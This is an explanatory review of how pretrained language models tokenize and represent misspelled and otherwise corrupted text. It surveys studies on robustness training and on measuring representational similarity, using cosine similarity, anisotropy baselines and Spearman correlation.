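# How pretrained language models represent noisy and corrupted text, and how training changes it

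## Noisy text and what a language model makes of it

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each word that could come next in a text. The models behind today's chatbots learn to do this from large collections of writing. People then use them on text that often contains mistakes, such as typing errors, letters that a scanner misread, or words that speech-recognition software left out. Human readers usually overlook such mistakes, but a model computes with numbers that depend on the exact spelling, so a mistake changes those numbers and sometimes the model's answer.

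Noisy text remains a problem for better models. Researchers knew by 2018 that misspellings could break neural translation systems, and *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that they still lower the scores of GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in 2026. On four sets of reasoning questions, the model averaged 90.8% correct with clean text and 81.5% after the researchers replaced one letter with a neighbouring key in a tenth of the words. With extended reasoning switched on, its score fell further, from 90.5% to 75.8%. Retention, the score on corrupted input divided by the score on clean input, was about 90% without extended reasoning and 84% with it. Each set had only 100 questions, so the difference between the two settings is less certain than the drop itself.

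### One misspelled word, from text to prediction

A user who means to type "The capital of France is" might type "capitla" instead of "capital". Before the model processes the prompt, a subword tokenizer splits the text into tokens, using a fixed procedure and a fixed vocabulary of pieces, many of them shorter than a word. A common word such as "capital" is usually a single token. "Capitla" is not in the vocabulary, so the tokenizer splits it into shorter pieces without ever comparing it with the word the user meant. The pieces might be "cap", "it" and "la", but the exact split differs from one tokenizer to another.

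The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token. The correct spelling gets one vector, which the model learned from thousands of sentences about capitals, while the misspelling gets three, which it learned from whatever other words contain those pieces.

These vectors pass through a stack of layers, usually 12 to 96 or more according to the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). In each layer, attention mixes information between positions. In simplified form, the model computes for position *i* the weighted sum *a*ᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ*x*ⱼ over that position and all earlier ones, where *x*ⱼ is the vector at position *j* and the weights αᵢⱼ add up to 1. A small feed-forward network then transforms each position separately. The model adds both results to the vector that was already there. The vector at a given position and layer is the token's representation,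 or hidden state. By the last layer, the representation of "is" has drawn on every token before it, including the pieces of "capitla". From that one vector the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and if all has gone well, "Paris" still gets the highest.

Whether it does depends partly on how well the early layers put the word back together. *From Tokens to Words* (Kaplan, Oren and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Llama2-7B, an open model from Meta. The researchers swapped, deleted or inserted a letter in words that normally take one token, then checked whether the hidden state of the word's last token was closest to the vector of the correctly spelled word. It was for about 40% of the words at the best layer, and for 66% in at least one layer. When they split correctly spelled words into arbitrary tokens instead, the figure at the best layer was above 80%, so the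 altered letters do damage beyond the splitting. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) points out that most evidence on this reassembly is correlational or comes from coarse interventions. It therefore shows roughly where the word reappears, but much less about which parts of the network rebuild it.

Sometimes recovery fails completely. Zhu and colleagues traced one arithmetic problem that the model had correctly answered with 14. Keyboard errors then lengthened the prompt from 48 tokens to 63, and two thirds of the attention went to fragments of the mistyped words. The model answered 4, a number copied from the problem.

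### Character noise, word noise and the units of each

Character noise means errors inside words. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, illustrate the four classic kinds with the sentence "Colorless green ideas smell furiously": replacement ("ideaa"), insertion ("greenm"), deletion ("Coorless") and transposition ("furioulsy"). Typing produces all four. Optical character recognition (OCR), the software that turns scanned pages into text, mainly makes replacement errors between characters that look alike, such as "l" and "1". Scripts typed through a conversion program have their own errors. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) notes that an existing Chinese test set includes mistakes in pinyin, the Latin spelling that many users type to get Chinese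 characters.

Word noise drops, reorders or replaces whole words. Speech transcription is a common source. *Resilience of Large Language Models for Noisy Instructions* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2024) includes an economics question in which "how will this affect" became "how well this affect" and "GDP" became "g p". Every word in the first error is spelled correctly, so a spelling checker won't flag it and the tokenizer won't break it into unusual pieces.

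The evidence is mixed on whether typos or changes to whole words do more harm. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) reports tests on models that sort user requests by purpose. Among the 28 models with reasonable accuracy on clean text, swapping adjacent words lowered accuracy by 2.2 percentage points on average, while typos lowered it by 1.3 to 26 points. The test used a single random draw of errors on 500 requests. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) tested five models on question answering and found that deleting words, or replacing them with function words such as "the", did more harm than shuffling letters inside words. The results probably differ because a swap leaves every word in the prompt, whereas a deletion removes information that the model may be unable to recover.

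Studies are also hard to compare because nearly every group has its own way of measuring the corruption rate, the share of the text that the experimenters alter.

| Study | What the rate counts | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | words with one altered character (for typing errors) | 5–30% |
| Zhao and colleagues | typos inserted, relative to the number of words | 10–70% |
| Garg and Beck | affected share of the tokens open to corruption | 10–100% |
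| Wang and colleagues | word error rate: words wrong, missing or added, relative to the clean text | about 5–35% |

"Ten percent noise" can therefore mean quite different amounts of damage. The same percentage does the most damage when it is a rate per character. If errors fell independently on just 4% of characters, about 18% of five-letter words would contain at least one.

Most of these errors are synthetic, meaning that a program inserts them into clean text. This gives researchers exactly the same text with and without errors, which they can use for training or measurement. But random errors may not look like anything a person would type. Zhao and colleagues built a generator that takes into account the keyboard layout and which hand types each key, and asked people to judge the results. English readers found 10 of 15 sentences natural on average, against fewer than 5 of 15 from a generator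 that ignored the keyboard. Models also performed better on the realistic errors, so a test built on random ones may overstate the harm to ordinary users. Researchers can instead use natural errors, and *Exploring Robustness of Multilingual LLMs on Real-World Noisy Data* (2025) collects more than 40,000 of them from corrections in Wikipedia's edit history. Models performed worse on text with these errors in all six languages tested.

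### How common errors are in real prompts

Wang and colleagues' figure uses the widest definition of noise. They had GPT-4 check 500 inputs from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that chatbot users had shared, and it found problems in more than 40% of them. Because that count includes grammatical mistakes and material unrelated to the user's question as well as typos, the share with spelling errors alone must be lower, by an unknown amount. The count also relies on one model's judgement.

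*PromptSet* (2024) gives a narrower estimate for prompts that programmers had written into their software. A spelling checker flagged close to 28,000 words, and removing capitalised words and names containing underscores left 16,989. Two of the researchers checked 200 of those by hand and found that only 33% to 40% were real mistakes. That rate implies a typo in roughly one prompt in eight. Casual users on phones probably make more errors, because developers have time to reread what they write.

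*Brain-to-Text Decoding* (2025), a study that recorded volunteers' brain activity as they typed with no chance to correct mistakes, reports errors in 3.9% of keystrokes and 65% of sentences. People normally fix many of these errors before they press Enter.

None of these sources gives the share of words affected in an average prompt, which would help in judging how realistic the experiments are. But if only one developer prompt in eight contains any typo, a test that damages every tenth word is much harsher than typical use. Its results apply more to the worst prompts, and to scanned or transcribed documents, than to the average chat message.

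### How models learn, and where robustness can enter

"Noise" can mean errors in the text given to a trained model, errors in the text it learned from, or, in much of machine learning, wrong labels, such as a hostile film review labeled positive. Label noise is a separate problem with its own methods. The first two are closely linked, because errors in the training text may prepare a model for errors in use. Grammatical mistakes hurt models less than scanning errors do, and Wang and colleagues suspect, though they did not test it, that this is because the web is full of bad grammar but has little badly scanned text.

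Pretraining is the first, general stage of training, on large amounts of text without task labels, and most of it uses one of three tasks. In next-word prediction, the model receives the beginning of a text and learns to raise the probability of the word that follows. Training minimizes the loss, which is −log *p*(next word), averaged over the text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in a newer draft of their textbook, describe this as the general method behind large language models. In masked-word prediction, the main task of Google's BERT (2018), training hides some words and the model learns to fill them in from the words on both sides. In the third task, reconstruction, the model receives a passage with parts removed or scrambled and learns to write out the missing parts or the whole original. Google's T5 (2019) learned by filling in missing stretches of text. The last two tasks involve repair,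 but the damage is usually a gap, which is easier to notice than a plausible wrong word.

Developers can try to make a model more robust to noise at several stages, including pretraining, when they can leave natural errors in the corpus, insert artificial ones or change the loss. The corpus is mostly web text, and Jurafsky and Martin note that developers filter it for quality, often with classifiers that favour text resembling Wikipedia or books. These filters probably remove some misspelled text that would have helped with robustness.

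Continued pretraining gives an existing model more of the same kind of general training, which takes far less computation than starting again. Jurafsky and Martin count it as a form of fine-tuning. For work on noise, it helps to distinguish it from other fine-tuning, because it needs only raw text and whatever it adds should be available in every later use of the model.

The task stage comes next and covers everything done to fit or protect a model for a particular use. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the task, and developers can corrupt some of those examples (noise augmentation) or add a penalty when the model treats clean and corrupted versions differently. They can also leave the model unchanged and correct the text before the model receives it. Wang and colleagues tested this approach under the name "re-pass", in which one language model rewrites the noisy instruction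 and a model then answers the rewritten version.

Two kinds of loss directly use pairs of clean and corrupted text, and both can be applied at more than one stage of training. A contrastive objective pulls the representations of two versions of a text together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. Distribution matching trains a model to give the same next-word probabilities on noisy input as the original model gives on clean input.

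### Similar representations and correct answers

Let *x* be a clean text, *x̃* its corrupted version and *y* the right answer. One goal is invariance, which means that the model represents both texts in nearly the same way, *h*(*x̃*) ≈ *h*(*x*). The other is that the model answers the corrupted text correctly, *f*(*x̃*) = *y*. People who use a model care about correct answers, but many training methods aim for invariance in the hope that correct answers will follow.

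If the top-layer vector at the end of the prompt were exactly the same for the clean and corrupted versions, the next-word probabilities would be the same too. The model would then give the same answer to both, even if that answer was wrong. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026), which tests small models on short prompts with errors like "capitla", includes prompts that the models fail because they lack the relevant fact, and matching the vectors would not correct those failures.

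When the vectors for clean and damaged text don't match exactly, their similarity is less closely tied to whether the model gives the same answer. A small shift in the vector can change the answer if two answers were almost equally probable, and a large shift can leave it unchanged if it lies in directions that the output step hardly uses. *Kronecker Embeddings* therefore measures separately how often the most probable next word stays the same and how similar the final hidden states are. Garg and Beck point out that getting the same answer from clean and damaged text does not show that the model carried out the same computation on both.

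Models should also not be invariant to some errors. If a typo turns "14 apples" into "41 apples", the sentence is still valid but means something different, and a model that represented the two alike would make arithmetic mistakes. Zhu and colleagues swapped adjacent characters in arithmetic problems that models had solved in clean form. The models then got 77% of the problems wrong when a swap hit a number, and 33% otherwise. Because typos in numbers can change the meaning of a problem, Zhao and colleagues kept theirs out of numbers, which makes their test fairer but somewhat less realistic.

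Experiments are needed to determine whether training a model to represent corrupted text similarly to clean text also makes its answers to corrupted text more accurate. They are also needed to determine whether such training helps more in pretraining, in continued pretraining or at the task stage.

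## How a spelling error changes the tokens a model receives

Many researchers think the tokenizer causes much of the trouble models have with noisy text, because a model computes everything from its tokens. Measurements published in 2026 partly support this view, but models that don't use subwords still lose a good deal of accuracy.

### How a tokenizer splits "studebt"

Many models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which builds its vocabulary from a sample of text. It starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring pieces until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 pieces and Llama 3's has about 128,000. To tokenize new text, the program splits each word into characters and applies the same merges in the order BPE made them.

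Hitting "b" instead of the neighbouring "n" key turns "student" into "studebt". A toy tokenizer with seven rules processes the two spellings as follows.

| Rule | "student" | "studebt" |
|---|---|---|
| start | s t u d e n t | s t u d e b t |
| e + n | s t u d en t | no change |
| s + t | st u d en t | st u d e b t |
| u + d | st ud en t | st ud e b t |
| e + b | no change | st ud eb t |
| en + t | st ud ent | no change |
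| st + ud | stud ent | stud eb t |
| stud + ent | student | no change |

Misspelling "student" as "studebt" prevents three of the tokenizer's merges and allows one that doesn't occur with the correct spelling. The model receives "stud", "eb" and "t" instead of the single token "student", so every later token in the prompt moves two positions along.

Real tokenizers have far longer lists, and they split words in different places. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) shows how several of them split "doctro", a typo for "doctor". GPT-4o's tokenizer produces "doct" and "ro", Llama 3.2's produces "do", "ct" and "ro", and multilingual BERT's produces "doc" and "tro", although all three keep the correct spelling whole. Very common typos may also stay whole. If "teh" appeared often enough in the text used to build a tokenizer, it probably has its own token, and a model can learn its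 meaning as it would for any other word.

The tokens in a rarer typo carry meanings from other words, as "stud" does from sentences about horses and earrings. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) gives the example of "youneg", a typo for "young", which is split into "you" and "neg". "You" is among the most common words in English and is unrelated to age.

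The false meaning sometimes shows up in a translation. In an example from *Adversarial Subword Regularization for Robust Neural Machine Translation* (Park, Sung and colleagues, 2020), the French word "taille" (size) lost an "l" and was split into "tail" and "e". One system's translation then included "a dehumanizing tail". The system used a single vocabulary for French and English, so "tail" probably kept its English meaning. In *Evaluating Robustness to Input Perturbations for Neural Machine Translation* (Niu, Mathur and colleagues, 2020), changing one letter of the Finnish verb "tuntuu" (seems) to make "tumtuu" changed the translation from "It certainly seems very likely" to "It will probably darken quite probably", presumably because the Finnish word for "dark", "tumma", starts with the same three letters.

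A typo can mislead a model even when it doesn't split a word into more tokens. Altıntaş and colleagues asked 14 models for the number of days in a "weak", and six that had answered correctly for "week" failed, although both words are single tokens.

### What survives of the original tokens

A typo can leave most of a word's tokens in place or replace all of them. In *Can Pretrained Language Models Derive Correct Semantics from Corrupt Subwords under Noise?*, Li, Liu and Gao (2023) classify errors by comparing the clean word's tokens, *S*, with the misspelled word's tokens, *S̃*. Tokens in both (*S* ∩ *S̃*) survive the error, the rest of *S* are missing, and the rest of *S̃* are additional. An error's class depends on which of these three groups are empty.

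They then tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT, three models from 2018 and 2019 that were trained to fill in hidden words. For each pair of spellings, they averaged the model's output vectors over each spelling's tokens and computed the cosine similarity of the two averages, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and falls as the angle between them grows.

| Class | Clean tokens → misspelled tokens | BERT | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
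|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact: the word was one token, now lost | tasty → ta, aa, sty | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Complete: the word was several tokens, all lost | s, tun → stu, nn | 0.41 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Partial: some tokens survive, others change | effect, iveness → efe, ect, iveness | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Additive: all survive, with extra ones | hil, ario, us → hil, ario, us, s, s | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
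| Missing: some are lost, none added | ins, ub, stan, tial → ins, stan, tial | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| For comparison: the clean word and "the" | | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.68 |

The name "intact" is confusing because it refers to the clean word, which the vocabulary stores whole, even though corruption damages such words the most. Changing "student" to "studebt" is an example. Li and colleagues left out "missing" corruption because it is so rare. Even among the abbreviations they found in tweets, only about half a percent fell into this class.

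The last row of the table provides a baseline for the other scores. Unrelated words can have quite similar vectors in these models, so a score of 0.5 may be very weak evidence that two words are related. After intact or complete corruption, the correct word's vector was less similar to the misspelled word's than to that of "the" in all three models. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because "the" is one whole-word token, like the clean words in the intact class, and this may account for some of the similarity. Even so, a score of 0.29 makes it unlikely that BERT still represented the misspelled word as "tasty".

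Severe cases are also common. When the researchers introduced neighbouring-key errors or swapped two letters inside sentiment adjectives, 50% to 58% of the misspelled words kept none of their original tokens, depending on the model. The share could be higher in ordinary prose, because common words are more likely to be single tokens. The additive class came only from words stretched for emphasis in tweets, such as "hilariousss", and never from a typo in the middle of a word.

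The models coped well when a large piece of the word survived, such as "upset" from "upsetting", and badly when only a small fragment was left, such as "lo" from "loot". Extra tokens also did harm. Li and colleagues found 23 words with at least three stretched spellings that differed only in how often one extra token appeared, and for 17 of them, every increase in repeats lowered the similarity. Extra tokens hurt more in the middle of a word, where BERT scored 0.59, than at the end, where it scored 0.70.

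The researchers also tested versions of the models that classify text as positive or negative, using misspellings of words these versions had classified correctly when clean. With ordinary typos, accuracy was 59% to 60% for intact corruption, 57% to 66% for complete corruption and 74% to 79% for partial corruption, where guessing would give about 50%. Accuracy mostly rose with similarity, but RoBERTa did slightly better on intact corruption than on complete corruption (60% and 57%), even though it represented the intact words less faithfully.

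Natural errors give similarly low scores. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes a test of two French versions of BERT on 100 misspelled words each from legal, medical and email text. The average similarity to the correct forms was 0.19 for legal text, 0.39 for medical text and 0.27 for email. Both studies tested words largely in isolation, whereas the sentence around a word in a prompt may help the model recover its meaning.

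### How far an error moves the token sequence

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured how much noise changes the token sequence of a whole text. Their token-edit distance is the number of tokens that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn the clean sequence into the corrupted one, divided by the length of the clean sequence. They tested two kinds of corruption, replacing 10% of characters at random and deleting 10% of words, with five families of tokenizers. Deleting words gave distances of 0.09 to 0.11, while replacing characters gave distances of 0.66 to 0.86, six to ten times as large. At higher corruption rates the ratio fell to about four.

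Much of that gap comes from counting typos per character and deletions per word, since errors in 10% of characters damage far more than 10% of words. The difference is smaller for a single edit, where one wrong character changed 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one deleted word changed 1.0 to 1.7. A typo therefore disturbs the token sequence more than deleting a word does, but by a factor closer to two or three than ten.

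Tao and colleagues mainly studied why some models cope with noise better than others. They took nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector, and checked how well the similarity between two vectors matched human judgements of how similar the sentences were. With 10% of words deleted, all nine models kept 87% to 89% of their clean score. With 10% of characters replaced, they kept 51% to 63%. Averaged over all corruption rates, the spread between models (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 2.2% for word noise and 14.2% for character noise. The researchers also compared the predicted probabilities of 18 next-word prediction models with and without noise. The spread was again larger for character noise (4.8%) than for word noise (2.0%), but the difference was smaller.

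Their explanation is that tokenizers split a misspelled word differently, but deleting a word has much the same effect in all of them. To test this, they kept the share of wrong characters fixed and grouped the errors into longer and longer blocks. As the blocks grew from one character to twelve, the token-edit distance per token fell from 0.73 to 0.36, and the spread between the embedding models fell from 14.3% to 5.6%. The spread was also smaller, at 5.6% and 8.6%, within two groups of models that shared a tokenizer.

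Neither result completely isolates the tokenizer's effect. A block of twelve wrong characters replaces a word or two and leaves the rest of the sentence clean, so character noise becomes more like word noise as the blocks get longer. Models with the same tokenizer often also have similar designs and training data, which could by themselves make their scores similar.

They also found that a word edit changed the representation about three times more than a character edit that changed the token sequence by the same amount. This makes sense because deleting a word removes its meaning, while the pieces of a misspelled word still carry clues to it. Token-edit distance is therefore a poor guide to which of two different kinds of error will do more harm.

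The most direct test uses a model without subwords. Google's CANINE reads single characters, so one wrong letter changes exactly one input unit. Tao and colleagues gave CANINE, BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT the same further training and then replaced 10% of characters, enough to damage about 41% of five-letter words. CANINE kept 70% of its score on clean text, while the three subword models kept 49% to 55%. With word noise, all four kept 85% to 90%, so CANINE wasn't more robust to every kind of noise.

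On average the subword models lost 47% of their score, while CANINE, which reads characters, lost 30%, a little over a third less. That difference may not all be due to the tokenizer, because the models had matching final training but different designs and pretraining. Much of the remaining loss must come from the wrong letters themselves, as Kaplan and colleagues' experiment on Llama2-7B also suggests. Tokenization seems to cause a substantial part of the damage from typos, probably less than half in this test, and a larger share of the differences between models.

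### Reading characters, bytes or pictures

Several designs avoid a fixed subword vocabulary. CharacterBERT (2020) works word by word but computes each word's vector from its letters, and researchers have since used it in search engines to handle misspelled queries. Google's CANINE reads characters and then compresses the sequence before its main layers. ByT5, also from Google, reads bytes, the units in which computers store text, with one byte for each unaccented English letter. Meta's Byte Latent Transformer groups bytes into patches, which are longer where the next byte is easy to predict. Typos are hard to predict, so they could shift the boundaries between patches, much as they shift the boundaries between subwords.

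Altıntaş and colleagues came close to a controlled test of whether bytes make a model more robust. They trained 14 models of about a billion parameters with the same design, sources of training text and starting values. Each used a different existing tokenizer, one of them ByT5's, which works on bytes. Native speakers wrote altered versions of simple questions in five languages. On typos, scanning errors and similar noise, the byte model lost 18% of its clean accuracy, compared with 22% for the average model.

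The advantage disappeared in English, except on common misspellings. The byte model lost 17% on typos and 19% on keyboard errors, compared with averages of 15% and 18%. On common misspellings it lost 6%, compared with 14%. The English part has only 40 basic questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but these results don't suggest that using bytes solves the problem of typos in English.

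Two subword tokenizers also matched the byte model's 18% across languages. One of them, TokenMonster, has only 32,000 tokens, all learned from English, and had the smallest average loss across all the kinds of alteration in the study. Altıntaş and colleagues suspect this is because it limits how many ways the same word can be split. TokenMonster also had the lowest accuracy on clean questions, 76% against an average of 84%, and the byte model was second lowest at 80%. Robustness scores that divide by clean accuracy can make weak models look more robust than they are, so the ranking overstates the practical benefit of both TokenMonster and the byte model's tokenizer.

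Processing text as bytes takes more computation than processing it as subword tokens, because the same text becomes a much longer sequence. In 100 billion training tokens, the byte model processed about 100 gigabytes of text, while the model with Gemma 2's tokenizer processed 471. *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) reports that byte-level models still consistently struggle to match subword models in training efficiency and task performance.

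Converting an existing model to read bytes may take less compute than training a byte-level model from scratch. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) describes byte-level models that learned from Llama 3.2 3B, a subword model. The researchers then trained both kinds on corrupted questions from HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most sensible continuation of a text. With spaces between the letters of the questions, the subword model's score stayed at 46.59 after ten passes through the training data, while a byte-level model's score rose from 48.78 to 56.07. This noise is extreme, but the result suggests that a subword vocabulary can limit how much a model gains from training on noisy text.

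Pixel models read text as images. Early versions turned a whole sentence into one image. PIXAR, a 2024 model, also produced its output as images, which OCR then had to convert to text. In *Enhancing Robustness of Autoregressive Language Models against Orthographic Attacks via Pixel-based Approach* (2025), Yang, Lan and colleagues describe a model that reads each word as a small image but predicts ordinary tokens, so its output doesn't need OCR. When they replaced half of the characters, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, rose from 139 to 485 for this model and from 269 to 79,457 for a similar model that read tokens.

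Those figures provide little evidence about typing errors, because the replacements came from other alphabets and the altered words still looked much like the originals. A subword tokenizer treats a Cyrillic "а" in "apple" as a completely different character from the Latin "a", but the two look almost identical in an image. A typing error such as "studebt" for "student" visibly changes the word, and this test doesn't show how well a pixel model would handle it. Both models were also tiny, with five hours of training on one graphics processor, and the pixel model transferred less well from English to related languages. Its perplexity on German was 121 times its perplexity on English, compared with 75 times for the token model.

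### Training on many ways to split a word

A cheaper remedy keeps the subword vocabulary and varies the splits during training. An ordinary model only ever receives "student" as one token, so it has little reason to learn that "stud" followed by "ent" means the same thing. Subword regularization, which Taku Kudo introduced in 2018, picks a split at random each time a sentence comes up. For translation, training maximizes

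Σ E[log *P*(*y* | *x*; *θ*)],

where the sum runs over the sentence pairs, *x* and *y* are random splits of the source sentence and its translation, *θ* stands for the model's parameters, and E is the average over splits. In practice the program draws one split per pass through the data, and likelier splits come up more often. BPE-dropout gets a similar effect by randomly skipping merges. If it skips the last rule in the toy list above, "student" stays as "stud" and "ent".

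Neither method exposes the model to misspellings, because the letters are always correct. Both can make "stud" a better clue to "student", but the model can't learn from them how to interpret "eb".

Subword regularization and BPE-dropout help translation systems handle artificial typos. Niu and colleagues trained systems for eight language directions and misspelled each word with a probability of 10%. From English to German, systems kept 74% of their clean-text score with standard BPE, 80% with subword regularization and 84% with BPE-dropout, and their clean-text scores were almost identical. BPE-dropout kept the largest share in all eight directions.

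The same systems showed no consistent gain on real noisy text, mostly from Reddit. Niu and colleagues suggest that the systems' training data already contained the common natural misspellings. Park and colleagues' results fit that explanation. They tested on the same collection of Reddit text but trained on about 232,000 French–English sentence pairs instead of 22 million. Subword regularization improved their French-to-English score from 27.6 to 29.3 on BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Random splitting seems to matter most when there is little training text, and large language models are trained on a lot of it.

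Park and colleagues trained on the subword splits that they estimated would hurt the translation most, rather than on random splits as in ordinary subword regularization. With typos in half of the words, their French-to-English system kept 57% of its score on clean text, compared with 39% for ordinary subword regularization and 30% for standard training.

*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (Steger, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies random splitting to general-purpose language models. The researchers trained a Llama model with a billion parameters to answer questions about the letters in words. It got 94% right with the usual tokens, but about 30 points less when the same, correctly spelled text was split at random. Training on random splits cut that drop to 0.6 points in one version, which scored 96.2% with the usual tokens. It also made the hidden states of differently split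 words more similar, especially in the deeper layers, which ordinary training on the task had not done. The test doesn't show that either change caused the other. Running the finished model takes no extra computation.

There is less evidence on actual typos. Steger and colleagues pretrained a very small model, with 50 million parameters, on randomly split text and tested it on the *TokSuite* questions. Accuracy on keyboard errors rose from 29% to 41%, which would match 17 right answers instead of 12 if there were 41 questions. Accuracy on contractions such as "Google's" fell from 59% to 41%. Perplexity on clean text rose from 30 to 53, partly because the model had also learned to write words in odd pieces. Steger and colleagues suggest avoiding this in later fine-tuning by randomly splitting only the input and keeping the usual tokens in the text the model learns to produce.

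## Measuring whether clean and corrupted text are represented alike

Whether a model represents "student" and "studebt" alike depends on how researchers measure similarity. They mostly use four methods: cosine similarity between two vectors, centered kernel alignment between two sets of vectors, trained probes, and the divergence between two sets of next-word probabilities. All four can make a model look more robust than it is.

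### Cosine similarity for words and sentences

The cosine similarity of two vectors *u* and *v* is

cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖),

where *u* · *v* is the sum of the products of matching entries and ‖*u*‖ is the length of *u*. It runs from 1 (same direction) through 0 (right angles) to −1 (opposite directions). Because the formula divides by the lengths, it misses any change that makes a vector longer or shorter without turning it.

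A misspelled word usually has more tokens than the correct one, so its vectors don't match up one to one. The usual solution, as in Li and colleagues' study, is to average them. If a word has *n* tokens with hidden states *h*₁ to *h*ₙ, its vector is

*w̄* = (1/*n*) Σ *h*ᵢ.

The word "student" is a single token with one vector, while the typo "studebt" is split into "stud", "eb" and "t". Researchers average the vectors for those three pieces and compute the cosine similarity between that average and the vector for "student". To represent a whole sentence, they average the vectors of all its tokens or take the vector at the last position.

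Averaging token vectors gives longer words higher similarity scores when one token changes. If the vectors of different tokens all had the same length and were at right angles to each other, changing one token would give a six-token word a score of 5/6, or 0.83, and a two-token word a score of 0.5.

Another option is to use only the last token, because Kaplan and colleagues found that attention in the early layers gathers a word's earlier pieces into its last one. If a model has already gathered the meaning of "studebt" into "t", averaging in "stud" and "eb" would make the recovery look worse than it is. *Word Form Matters* (Chenxi Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares the single token of a correct word with the last token of its scrambled version.

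To validate their measure, the researchers scrambled the same words to different degrees. When two versions of a word differed greatly in how scrambled they were, the one with the less similar vector almost always changed the model's next-word probabilities more. But heavier scrambling would probably both lower similarity and change the predictions more, so the test doesn't show that similarity is informative among equally damaged words. Garg and Beck address this by also testing whether cosine similarity predicts recovery within each type and rate of corruption.

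Similarity scores also depend on the layer. In *TokDrift* (2025), small changes to naming and spacing in code gave similarities of almost 0 at the input layer and much higher ones in later layers.

### When unrelated words already look alike

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the cosine similarity between randomly chosen words in GPT-2. It averaged about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and was close to 1 in the last layer. The vectors lie in a narrow cone, which is called anisotropy. If random words average 0.99, a score of 0.95 for the same word in two sentences means its two vectors are less alike than those of two random words are on average.

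Ethayarajh's remedy is to compute a baseline for each layer, the average cosine of random word pairs, and subtract it. The size of the remainder still needs care. In an invented example, clean and misspelled words have an average similarity of 0.95, and unrelated words have 0.90. The raw score looks nearly perfect, while the difference of 0.05 looks negligible. Since the score could rise at most 0.10 above the baseline, the model has closed half of the remaining gap:

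(0.95 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.5.

With a baseline of 0.20, the same 0.95 would close 94% of the gap. If we apply this calculation to Li and colleagues' results, using "the" as the unrelated word, RoBERTa's 0.85 for words stretched by extra letters closes 46% of the gap, and BERT's 0.69 closes none of it.

Newer models have the same problem to very different degrees. *Learning to Look at the Other Side* (2025) reports that the similarity between random words jumps in the second layer of every Llama model tested, then falls. *Kronecker Embeddings* compares six recent large models and finds about 60 times more anisotropy in GPT-OSS-120B than in the next most anisotropic model. A baseline measured on one model or layer therefore can't be used for another.

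Timkey and van Schijndel found in *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) that a few dimensions can dominate cosine similarity. The measure is a sum with one term per dimension, *u*ᵢ*v*ᵢ / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖), so they could calculate each dimension's contribution. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 dimensions accounted for 97% of the average similarity between random words. When they removed a single dimension from BERT's second-to-last layer, the new similarity scores explained only about 5% of the variation in the original scores.

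They then set individual dimensions to zero and measured how much the models' predictions changed. The dimensions that contributed most to the cosine were not the ones that affected the predictions most. A model could therefore repair a typo in the dimensions that matter for its predictions while the cosine hardly changes, or the cosine could change a lot without that repair.

Timkey and van Schijndel recommend standardizing each dimension by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. Some studies only subtract the average. *IsoScore* (2021) points out that this brings the average similarity of random pairs to about zero no matter how the vectors are spread, so a zero baseline after this step doesn't show that a model uses its dimensions evenly. Another option is Spearman correlation, which replaces each entry with its rank within the vector, so an enormous entry counts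 only as the highest rank.

### How far one wrong letter moves a word

*Semantics or spelling?* (Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel, 2024) tested how far a single wrong letter moves a word's vector, and the result depended heavily on the choice of measure. The researchers took 68,725 words of more than three letters from Wikipedia and replaced one random letter in each with another. They ran both spellings through 11 models from the BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, XLNet and BLOOM families, released between 2018 and 2022, with 109 million to 1.6 billion parameters. For each spelling they averaged the last-layer vectors of the word's tokens, then compared the averages by cosine and by Spearman correlation. They tested the words alone and then inside natural 100-word passages that differed only in that letter.

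For words alone, the average cosine between the clean and misspelled versions was close to 1 in BLOOM, RoBERTa and the smallest GPT-2. The Spearman correlations for single-token words were only 0.2 to 0.5 across the models, so a few dominant dimensions probably produced the high cosines. The cosines are therefore weak evidence that the typo hardly mattered.

Adding the passage clearly raised the similarity for BERT and XLNet but had almost no effect on BLOOM, RoBERTa and the larger versions of GPT-2. Even with context, the Spearman correlation for single-token words averaged about 0.5.

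Words with fewer tokens moved further. GPT-2 has a single token for "contenders", but splits "contelders" into "cont", "e", "ld" and "ers", none of which is the original token. Words with the most tokens had similarities close to 1. Matthews and colleagues take this as a sign that models can in principle use context to make up for noise. Averaging over tokens probably explains part of this similarity, since a word with many tokens keeps most of them after one wrong letter. Most English words have only one or two tokens, so the typical word is among those that moved further.

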